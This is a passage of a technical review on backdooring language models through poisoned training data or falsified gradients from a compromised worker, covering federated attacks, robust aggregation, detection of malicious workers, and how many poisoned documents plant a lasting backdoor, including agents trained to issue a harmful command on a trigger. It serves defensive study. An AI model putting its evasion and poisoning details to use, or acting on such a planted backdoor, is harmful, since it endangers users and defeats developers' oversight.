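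Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to Adam's normalization, which keeps training from diverging as abruptly as it can under SGD. That cannot be the whole explanation, since false gradients easily disrupted training under Adam. The experiment cannot determine whether no images produce harmful enough gradients under Adam or whether such images exist and the search missed them.

The attack was strongest when pixels could take any value, weaker when the poison had to be a valid image, and weaker still when it had to stay close to a real photograph. The failed SGD runs used valid images. The attack also worked on vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of language models, but it was much less successful and needed a larger share of poison.

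In the experiment, data poisoning could be as severe as gradient tampering in the worst case but succeeded less often. But the setup differed greatly from a large training run. It was an availability attack on small image classifiers, and the smallest share tested, 1%, is ten times what one worker in a thousand contributes.

The attacker in this experiment is much more like a compromised worker than like someone who publishes poisoned web pages. A worker has the current weights and could in principle change its examples at every step, but an attacker who controls it would have little reason to poison examples instead of sending false gradients.

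Poison fixed before training begins has done less damage to image classifiers. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues corrupted 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, a serious loss but still well above random guessing. In the same test, the earlier method of Lu and colleagues lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The size of the improvement suggests that failed poisoning attempts are weak evidence about what poisoned data can do, since a better search may succeed.

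### How precisely text can steer a language model

Experiments on language models show that ordinary-looking text can have very specific effects on the weights. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, trained a text generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training on the paraphrases would change another model in a chosen way. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for 96 steps on 98,304 paraphrases and recorded whether each weight in a selected patch of 21 by 21 output weights had gone up or down. The pattern of increases and decreases formed a QR code that a phone could scan. In a smaller version of the experiment, the paraphrases still looked like normal ones.

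The QR code experiment shows surprising control, but it falls well short of reproducing an arbitrary gradient. The target fixed only the direction of change for 441 weights and left the other weights free. The generator also wrote all the training text, whereas a single worker supplies a small fraction of each batch. Thrush and colleagues ran the experiment only once because of its cost.

Thrush and colleagues succeeded when the model they used to design the text trained with Adam, and failed when it trained with SGD. Adam therefore does not always prevent an attacker from steering a model through data, despite the failure under Adam in the image experiments. An attacker who accounts for the optimizer may do much better than one who only tries to imitate a particular gradient, although no one has yet shown this with a small share of poisoned text.

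### Why a backdoor needs only one direction

The equivalence question matters much less for backdoors than for attacks that ruin a model. Let b be an example that combines the trigger with the response the attacker wants. Training on b gives the gradient G(θ, {b}), and a step against this gradient makes the response more likely. A real example produces this gradient, so it belongs to A(θ) by definition, and the attacker doesn't need to reproduce an arbitrary false one.

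A fixed example also remains useful to the attacker as the weights change. Each time an honest worker processes b, it computes a new gradient at the current weights, which again points in the direction that most quickly teaches the response. The gradient shrinks towards zero once the model has learned the response, but by then the attacker has succeeded. Ruining the model is harder, because poisoned examples have less effect as the model fits them, while the honest examples continue to improve it. This may partly explain why availability attacks through data have been so difficult.

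Even when planting a backdoor, a worker that tampers with its gradient can send a much larger vector than a real example would produce, and it can choose when to send it. These advantages affect how strongly and how quickly it can push the model, but someone who controls only data can push it in the same direction.

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, tested a more demanding version of this idea on language models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their purpose was defensive. By planting a secret response to a secret prompt, a dataset's owner could later check whether someone else's model had trained on the data. The planted text had gradients that pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret pair, though neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training text.

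They prepared this text with one trained model, mixed it into a dataset and then trained new models from different starting weights. The new models learned the secret even though less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned, and their performance on standard benchmarks did not change significantly. For the largest model, the probability of such a strong match by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. The poisoned text implanted a hidden behaviour by approximating a single gradient direction, without the attacker needing to observe or adjust the training run.

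The test of success was fairly lenient, since a token of the secret response counted as correct if it was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The attacker also had to know the model's architecture and tokenizer. For comparison, Bouaziz and colleagues put the secret prompt and response directly in the training data, which worked best. The indirect method had the advantage of keeping the secret text out of the dataset, where a filter might have found it.

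## What a worker gains by sending false gradients

A worker can already push a model towards a backdoor with poisoned examples, so falsifying its gradient is useful only if that achieves something more. The usual view is that it achieves much more. Lyu and colleagues report that false updates are much more effective than poisoned data in federated learning, but they rely on experiments from 2018 that used small models and attackers who faced few of the limits of a large training cluster.

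### One worker against a plain average

Blanchard and colleagues supplied the theory in 2017. They proved that one unconstrained worker can make a plain average come out as any vector it likes. Suppose the attacker wants the average to be U while the other N − 1 workers send g_1, g_2 and so on. It sends

N · U − (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_(N−1))

The honest gradients cancel, and the average is exactly U. The same method works against any weighted average that gives the attacker a nonzero weight.

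The proof assumes that the attacker knows what everyone else will send and that nobody limits or inspects the vector it sends. The second assumption matters more as the number of workers grows, because with 1,000 workers the attacker must send a change 1,000 times as large as the one it wants in the average. Blanchard and colleagues used the result to show that one worker can prevent training from converging, but did not consider backdoors.

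### The federated backdoor experiments of 2018

Two groups applied the idea to backdoors and similar targeted errors the following year. Both worked on federated learning, in which each participant trains its own copy of the model for a while and then sends a server the total change in its weights. The server averages these changes and adds the result to the shared model.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters and a next-word predictor with 10 million. The classifier had 100 participants, of whom 10 took part in each round. The word predictor had 83,293 participants, each representing one Reddit user, and 100 took part in each round. The attacker trained a backdoored model and scaled up its update to offset the averaging, so the backdoored model more or less replaced the shared one.

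A single such update immediately raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% without affecting the model's ordinary accuracy, while one round of poisoned data alone had no effect. Although the backdoor faded as honest participants went on training, even a fairly weak one remained effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted very early soon disappeared, but those planted near the end of training tended to last. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that early honest updates are large and overwrite the backdoor, whereas late ones mostly cancel each other out.

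An attacker who controlled several participants could keep the backdoor in the model. In the word predictor, controlling 0.01% of participants, or about 8, gave an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. The paper's introduction gives 400 as the number of data poisoners needed to match this, but its results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000. For the image classifier, 1% of participants sending false updates did as well as 20% with poisoned data.

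Bagdasaryan and colleagues also mention that poisoned data was enough to break an older scheme in which the server applied each participant's update directly, without averaging. This suggests that the false update was useful mainly because it undid the averaging.

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested an attacker who controlled one participant out of 10 or 100. Their models were small networks that classified pictures of clothing or predicted income from census records. The attacker wanted the model to mislabel one specific example without using a trigger. In the test with ten participants, the shared model was highly confident in the wrong label after the third round, and it still learned its main task. Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the image to the attacker's shard did not cause the model to mislabel it.

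The two groups disagreed about whose attack was more practical. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that Bhagoji and colleagues' attack works only while the attacker takes part in every round, and *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) makes the same criticism of a single-participant attack of this kind. Bhagoji and colleagues replied that replacing the model is ineffective until the model has nearly converged.

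These results established that averaging alone is no defence, but they are now mainly of historical interest because the largest model involved had 10 million parameters, compared with two trillion in the largest run that Fan and colleagues describe.

### How much of the advantage remains

Even within federated learning, later authors have doubted that the early results apply to real systems. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar and colleagues, re-examined poisoning attacks on production systems and argued that they do much less harm under realistic conditions. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic, because it assumes a more powerful attacker.

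A worker in a training cluster also influences only one step at a time, and the optimizer limits how far that step can move the model's weights. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) used a peak step size of 0.0002 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. At that step size, by the bound that Kingma and Ba give for Adam, one step can move a weight by at most about 0.0006, whatever the worker sends. An attacker therefore cannot replace the model in one step and would have to control the worker for many steps.

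An oversized gradient could still determine the direction of each of those steps, since clipping after the average leaves the false gradient's share unchanged. To match the sum of 999 honest gradients that point the same way, it would have to be about 1,000 times the ordinary length. Anyone who looked at the individual gradients would notice this immediately, but in an ordinary all-reduce nobody does, so the operator would have to infer it from the length of the average. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that this length also jumps during normal training, so a single jump is weak evidence of tampering. An attacker who needed an oversized gradient at every step would leave a much clearer pattern.

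Limiting each contribution before averaging is more effective. *Covenant-72B* did this by scaling contributions to the median size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a related defence that caps every participant's update and adds random noise. Their attack then needed at least 5% of the participants in a round, or 50 out of 1,000, instead of one. Tighter caps and more noise stopped the attack but also made the model noticeably worse at its main task.

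Once an operator enforces such a cap, one worker in a thousand contributes a thousandth of each update. If the worker pushes in the same direction for 1,000 steps, its contributions add up to one full-sized gradient, and honest workers' gradients may not counteract this if the backdoor's trigger never occurs in their data. But the worker could contribute about as much by filling its shard with backdoor examples. The cap removes the main advantage that false gradients had in 2018, which was their size.

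Sending false gradients has two other, smaller advantages. The worker can send a vector that no example would produce, although a backdoor hardly needs one. It can also adapt to the other workers' updates. When Bhagoji and colleagues let the attacker estimate those updates from earlier rounds, the model's confidence in the wrong label in the second round was 0.82, compared with 0.63 without the estimate. By the fourth round it was 1.0 with the estimate and 0.99 without it, so adapting made the attack faster but barely stronger. A compromised worker that poisons examples could also adapt, by changing them at every step. When Bouaziz and colleagues allowed this, false gradients still did more damage, but the attackers in their study were trying to ruin the model rather than plant a backdoor.

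### How robust aggregation works

Robust aggregation limits the influence of outliers. The simplest method takes the median of the workers' values for each parameter instead of the average. If five workers report 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 and 100, the average is about 20 and the median is 0.10. In a run with 1,000 workers, one false value can move the median no further than the next honest value.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that compares whole gradients. For each worker's gradient, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 closest other gradients, where n is the number of workers and f is the maximum number that may be malicious. It then uses the gradient with the lowest total and discards the rest. Counting the distances to all the other gradients would be unsafe, because one malicious worker could send a distant vector that pulls the average towards an accomplice's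 gradient.

The computation required is one obstacle to using such rules on a large model. Krum compares every pair of workers, so 1,000 workers require 499,500 comparisons of full gradients per step. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) notes that the median's computation grows only in proportion to the number of workers, and that the median needs no estimate of how many are malicious. Both rules need each worker's individual values, but an ordinary all-reduce delivers only their sum.

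The more basic obstacle is that honest workers' gradients also differ. If only one worker's batch contains text in a rare language, its gradient is large for the parameters that matter to that language, while every other worker's is near zero. With a thousand workers, a plain average keeps a thousandth of that gradient, but the median discards it as an outlier. If this happens at every step, the model may never learn the language.

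Blanchard and colleagues' own guarantee shows how strict the requirement is. Let s be the typical distance between an honest worker's gradient and the true gradient g. They prove that Krum is safe if

k · s < ‖g‖

where k depends on the number of workers. Their formula gives a k of about 4.8 for ten workers with one malicious, and about 45 for 1,000 workers with one malicious. In the larger run, the guarantee therefore applies only if honest gradients typically lie within about 2% of the true one. A worker that processes a few text sequences per step is unlikely to be that accurate. Bigger batches help slowly, since a worker needs 100 times as many examples to reduce s to a tenth. Krum may still work when the condition fails, but the proof no longer covers it.

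Workers disagree more in federated learning because people's data differ. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that switching to median-based aggregation cut their word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%, even without an attack. This is less of a problem in a cluster because, as Wang and colleagues note, whoever distributes the data can reduce the differences between workers.

Even with similar data, these rules may not stop a targeted attack. Bhagoji and colleagues gave ten participants data from the same source and aggregated with Krum, which selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. With the median, the model gave the wrong label a confidence of close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. One participant in ten has far more influence on a median than one worker in a thousand, so the median result may not carry over to a large run. The problem with Krum is more general, because it applies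 one participant's update without averaging it with the others, and an attacker can exploit this by sending an update that looks typical. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this made their backdoor easier to plant.

The designers of both rules wanted to ensure that training converges, which a backdoor attacker wants as well.

### A test on language models

In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) tested whether malicious workers could be detected during language model training. They split a model with 0.6 billion parameters into 16 consecutive stages and assigned 8 workers to each, for a total of 128. Two workers at each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the malicious workers were active at any one time.

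Workers in such a pipeline pass intermediate results forward to the next stage and gradients of those results back. SENTINEL places trusted verifier machines between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals it receives and bans workers whose signals repeatedly depart too far from it. The verifiers set their baseline during the first 1,000 steps, when all workers must be honest.

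Dolatabadi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged workers that were malicious with the share of malicious workers that were flagged. For 12 attacks on the forward signals, the scores were between 88% and 100%. For 12 attacks on the backward gradients, eight scores were between 86% and 100%, and four were zero. The verifiers typically caught crude attacks within about seven steps, but took 100 to 230 steps to catch some subtler ones.

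The attacks that escaped detection entirely did limited damage, leaving the model with a loss of 3.89 to 3.99, compared with 3.82 for an undisturbed run. Without a verifier, several of the cruder attacks pushed the loss above 7. Detection was weaker in a larger test with a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, with an F1 score of about 80%, but the final loss was still within 0.05 of the undisturbed run.

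Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that whatever their method misses has little effect on convergence, and they prove a version of this. That is reassuring for an operator worried about a ruined model, but it is weak evidence about backdoors, because a backdoor also has little effect on the average loss and all the attacks in the study were meant to disrupt training. The method also does not inspect the gradients that workers average with each other, which are what a data-parallel worker would tamper with.

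### What faulty chips show about small errors

Hardware faults provide another kind of evidence, because they put small errors into the gradients of real language models. Meta attributed six of the interruptions in its 54-day run to silent data corruption.

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's production tests. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, under otherwise identical conditions. The largest error in a single step's gradient was 5.1% of the correct gradient's length. During pretraining, the loss curves were nearly identical to those of the healthy machine, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy model's.

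The drift was about equally fast on most of the machines, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the errors only nudged training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then drove the models apart. Most of the models they fine-tuned on faulty machines performed about as well as the one fine-tuned on a healthy machine, and disagreed with it no more than a model trained with a different random seed did. So a lasting change in the weights need not cause a lasting change in behaviour. But one model had zero accuracy on its task after a spike in the loss near the end of fine-tuning.

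Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately caused faults by flipping bits during training on a single GPU. They introduced a fault about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had a loss of 3.34, compared with 3.26 without faults. Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Clipping reduced most of the severe errors but did not remove them all. When an error made the gradient's length infinite, clipping shrank every entry to zero. In a distributed run, this would discard all the workers' contributions for that step.

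A fault's immediate effect poorly predicts its lasting effect. Xia and colleagues introduced errors into different parts of two small language models. Errors in the part of the attention mechanism that decides which earlier words are relevant barely changed the loss at first, but left the largest deviation at the end of training. Errors in several other parts caused larger jumps that later faded.

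Making a detector more sensitive to errors also makes it flag more ordinary variation. One of Xia and colleagues' detectors compares each worker's internal signals with the median of the others. At its most sensitive setting, it caught all 48 small faults in a one-billion-parameter model but also raised false alarms on 16.5% of clean steps. At the setting they chose, it raised no false alarms in 200 clean steps but caught only 17 of the 48 small faults. It caught 41 of 48 large faults. Altenbernd and colleagues had more success by repeating any suspicious step, which brought the loss back to normal.

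In the experiments by Ma et al. and Altenbernd et al., one machine did all the training, so nothing diluted its errors. If one worker in a thousand had the worst error that Ma et al. measured, the average across workers would change by roughly 0.005%, but a deliberate error of the same size could do more. The studies show that a normal loss curve does not prove that the gradients are correct, but they do not show whether an attacker could use errors this small to plant a chosen behaviour.

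### One worker among thousands

None of the experiments described here shows one tampering worker among thousands planting a backdoor in a large language model, and there may be no public demonstration of it. The 2018 word predictor experiment comes closest in number of participants. The attacker needed to control only one of 83,293, but only 100 contributed to each round, and the model was tiny by current standards. The most similar attack is the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted in a language model, but their attacker controlled an entire group of the model's layers, a much larger role than one data-parallel worker has.

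## How many poisoned documents a lasting backdoor needs

A worker that computes its gradients correctly can still plant a backdoor if it trains on poisoned documents. Whether a single worker could hold enough of them depends on how many a backdoor needs. Researchers measure this either as a poison count, which is the number of poisoned documents, or as a poisoning rate, which is their share of all the training data. If a backdoor needs a fixed rate, ten times as much clean data requires ten times as much poison. If it needs a fixed count, the poison's share of the data shrinks as runs grow, and one machine could easily hold all of it.

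### Early results at a fixed rate

The first experiments on pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, set the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested four attacks on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, each with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Three of the attacks were backdoors, and the fourth tried to change the model's stated beliefs without a trigger. The researchers then put the models through clean post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and behave safely. Three of the four attacks survived, but a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. The simplest attack, a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

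Zhang and colleagues set a low bar for persistence, counting an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, compared with a model trained without poison. They also trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so their results could not show whether larger runs need more poison.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes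 on half and on double that amount, making eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and they ran each of the resulting 24 setups three times with different random seeds.

They used the gibberish backdoor because it can be measured while pretraining is still going on. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can't be, since a model that has not yet learned to refuse will give such answers anyway. To measure gibberish they used perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

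perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p_t )

where p_t is the probability the model gave to token number t. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues let each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the results. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and they counted it as a success.

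The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. A set of 100 documents was not enough at any size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, yet the results were similar.

Anthropic, which helped run the study, published a summary with curves showing when the backdoor appeared. With 500 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes showed almost no effect for the first fifth of training, then learned the behaviour between roughly 25% and 55% of the way through. With 250, the change came later, and the smallest model learned the behaviour last and least well. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The runs with 100 documents therefore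 ended close to the point where the larger models start to learn, so treating 100 as a safe number would be unwise.

The simplest explanation for why the extra clean data did not dilute the poison is that clean text never contains the trigger, so it gives the model no examples that contradict the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because doubling the clean data for a model of fixed size also made little difference.

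### Density and successive steps

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments to test whether the arrangement of the poison matters. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied how often a batch contained poison (every step, every second step or every fifth) and what share of each poisoned batch was poison (10%, 25% or 50%).

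The number of poisoned examples a model needed did not depend on how often poisoned batches appeared, but it rose when each poisoned batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. If 500 poisoned examples share one batch, they produce only one step, with no later poisoned step to make up for what the first left unlearned. Adam's limit on the size of each step may also contribute, since doubling the poison in a batch need not double the size of the update. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

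A single worker could not reach these densities. A worker that supplies a thousandth of each batch can poison at most 0.1% of it, or about one sequence in Pythia's batches of 1,024. If the hypothesis about successive steps is right, a low density does not protect the model, because the same number of poisoned examples is spread over more training steps.

The stage of pretraining at which the poisoning happened mattered little. In another test, the researchers took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches and trained them on fully poisoned batches. At the same learning rate, all three had learned the behaviour after four batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

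### Fine-tuning

The count also mattered more than the rate in fine-tuning, the shorter training on curated examples that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples it took. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

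attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the weak dependence on dataset size is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. The language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Changing the learning rate had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples, the number needed rose from 20 at the highest learning rate tested to 90 at the lowest. So the "near-constant number" holds across different amounts of clean data but changes with the training settings.

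The timing of the poison also mattered in fine-tuning, in ways that Souly and colleagues could not fully explain. Poison spread evenly through the dataset worked best. The effect of poison at the start mostly wore off during the clean training that followed. At the end, 100 or more examples worked well when the learning rate stayed constant, but poison there had little effect when the learning rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training runs. Strangely, 20 examples were enough to teach the behaviour at the start but not at the end. The researchers suspect that the clean fine-tuning before the late poison had made the behaviour harder to learn.

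### How much clean training removes

Backdoors planted through data fade under clean training, as do those planted with false gradients in federated learning. Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps after the poison stopped, and the attack success rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures, so they drew no general rule. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

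In a separate run, the model received five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then finished on clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the one before. The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it largely stopped doing so as clean training continued.

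Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer in English even when a question was in German. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero for Pythia. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired its backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. They concluded that their pretraining backdoors do not persist through post-training. But the test favoured the defender, because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. The training was also far smaller than real post-training, and they list persistence under realistic safety training as an open question.

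Earlier evidence, however, suggests that backdoors in large models can survive post-training. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to have two kinds of backdoor. Standard post-training failed to remove them, particularly from larger models and from those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training among the methods that backdoors can resist. But Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors through fine-tuning, so their result is weak evidence about whether a backdoor would last if it came from a few hundred documents scattered through a pretraining corpus.

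A newer result suggests that different kinds of clean training differ in how well they weaken a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49% in one with 3 billion. Reinforcement learning then failed to reduce the rates further, and after 150 steps they were 44% and 55%. Poisoned examples made up half of the data used to plant the backdoor, a far higher share than in any of the pretraining studies.

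### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from poisoned pretraining to a finished agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text and turned each into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue one fixed, harmful command whenever the trigger appeared. In the main experiments, the poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about 500,000 short documents, and they trained every poisoned model three times.

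All the post-training was clean, and there was more of it than in the earlier studies:

- supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples of good answers, half of the main set being command-line work
- preference training on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers
- reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check

Hu and colleagues tested two types of trigger. One was a rare string that never occurs in normal text, so an attacker would have to get it into something the agent reads. The other was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. After all the post-training, the ordinary trigger had a success rate of 92.7% in the 4-billion-parameter agent, and the rare one had a success rate of 10.5%.

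With the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's average success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed about the same after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model can't show the behaviour reliably because it doesn't yet know how to respond in a conversation, which clean fine-tuning teaches it. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore underestimate the danger, since its success rate was just 1.3% in one of the three runs.

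Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the average final success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With the rare trigger, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of text with the same proportion of poison, so the amount of poison cannot explain the trend. Individual runs varied widely. With the ordinary trigger, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

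Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On held-out command-line tasks without the trigger, no post-trained model issued the harmful command.

### One hit in 32 attempts

Hu and colleagues measured these success rates by having the agent respond 32 times to each of roughly 1,000 test prompts and counting a prompt as a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. They argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. It is a reasonable measure of what an attacker eventually gets, but it greatly overstates the chance of success on a single attempt. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, the rates per attempt were 50.9% with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one.

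The two measures together reveal something about how the backdoor behaves. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one hit in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^32

If the rare trigger had worked with probability p = 0.018 on every attempt, about 44% of prompts would have had at least one hit in 32 attempts, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The hits must therefore have been concentrated on a minority of prompts.

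Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers. In the test with the ordinary trigger, users asked for help setting up software, where a command of this kind is less out of place. In the test with the rare trigger, the trigger came alongside an unrelated task, and Hu and colleagues had removed requests that resembled requests for setup help.

### Fewer documents in the agent experiments

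Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison, using the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare trigger. The success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% of the data poisoned, 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01%), and 1.4% with 2,500 (0.0005%). Without the trigger, the rate on the same tasks was zero.

The 1.4% result shows that a trace of the backdoor survived, but it is weak evidence that the backdoor was usable. It amounts to 14 prompts out of 1,000, and 0.07% of individual attempts, or about 22 in 32,000, produced a harmful command. The result also comes from a single run, and using twenty times as many poisoned documents worked slightly less well, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance.

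Further single runs, in which the amount of training data varied with model size, point to the same difficulty. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five runs, including one at 4 billion parameters with the ordinary trigger. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, it was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters but 20.8% at 1.7 billion, far above the 4.0% that models of that size averaged in the main experiment with ten times as many documents. The results vary too much between runs to settle whether the number of poisoned documents or the poisoning rate matters for this backdoor.

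### What the count depends on

Poisoning with 250 documents always worked in Souly and colleagues' study and never in Hu and colleagues', but the documents differed in length. Those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while those of Hu and colleagues averaged about 200, as calculated from their rates and counts. The 250 documents in the first study therefore contained a similar amount of text (420,000 tokens) to 2,500 documents in the second (500,000 tokens). That amount of poison reliably produced gibberish in the first study, but in the second it produced a command in fewer than one attempt in a thousand.

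Souly and colleagues measured their 250-document backdoor at the end of pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured theirs after extensive post-training. Comparing the two results therefore cannot show how much of the gap is due to the behaviour and how much to the clean training that followed.

Comparisons within a single study are safer, and they show that the behaviour matters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not survive post-training, while backdoors that made it produce gibberish survived at a hundredth of the poisoning rate. Hu and colleagues found large differences even for the same behaviour and poisoning rate, depending on which of two styles they used for the poisoned documents. Their results given above are all for the stronger style. With the weaker style, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent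 succeeded 3.2% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour before post-training. Souly and colleagues say they don't know whether more complex behaviours need more data, and Anthropic adds in its summary that earlier work had already found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish. The study by Souly and colleagues does show that, for a given simple behaviour, adding clean data does little to raise the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, at least up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens.

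### Damage to clean performance follows the rate

Poison can also make a model worse at its ordinary work, and here the rate does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on data with various proportions of poison. They compared each with a clean model of the same design and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

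Δ = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

where ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent a changed with the size of the model and over the course of training, and it was generally not a whole number. If a were 1.5, for example, cutting the poisoning rate to a hundredth would cut the damage to a thousandth.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the loss on clean data is ½θ² and the loss on poison is ½(θ − 1)². Training on the mixture minimizes

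(1 − ε) · ½θ² + ε · ½(θ − 1)²

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The poison has moved the parameter by ε, but the clean loss has risen by only ½ε², because the clean loss is flat at its lowest point. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any sufficiently smooth loss when training reaches a proper minimum. They suggest that real models depart from it because training stops while many directions in the space of weights are still nearly flat, and in those directions a little poison can move the weights a long way. They describe the application of this idea to language models as a hypothesis.

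They did not measure whether any backdoor worked, and they used higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies did, so their formula may not hold at 0.00016%. If it roughly holds, a fixed set of 250 documents becomes harder to notice as a model of a given size trains on more clean text, because the damage shrinks while the backdoor remains. That fits the benchmark results from Souly and colleagues, in which one of their poisoned Pythia models scored about the same as the clean one.

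### One worker's share of the poison

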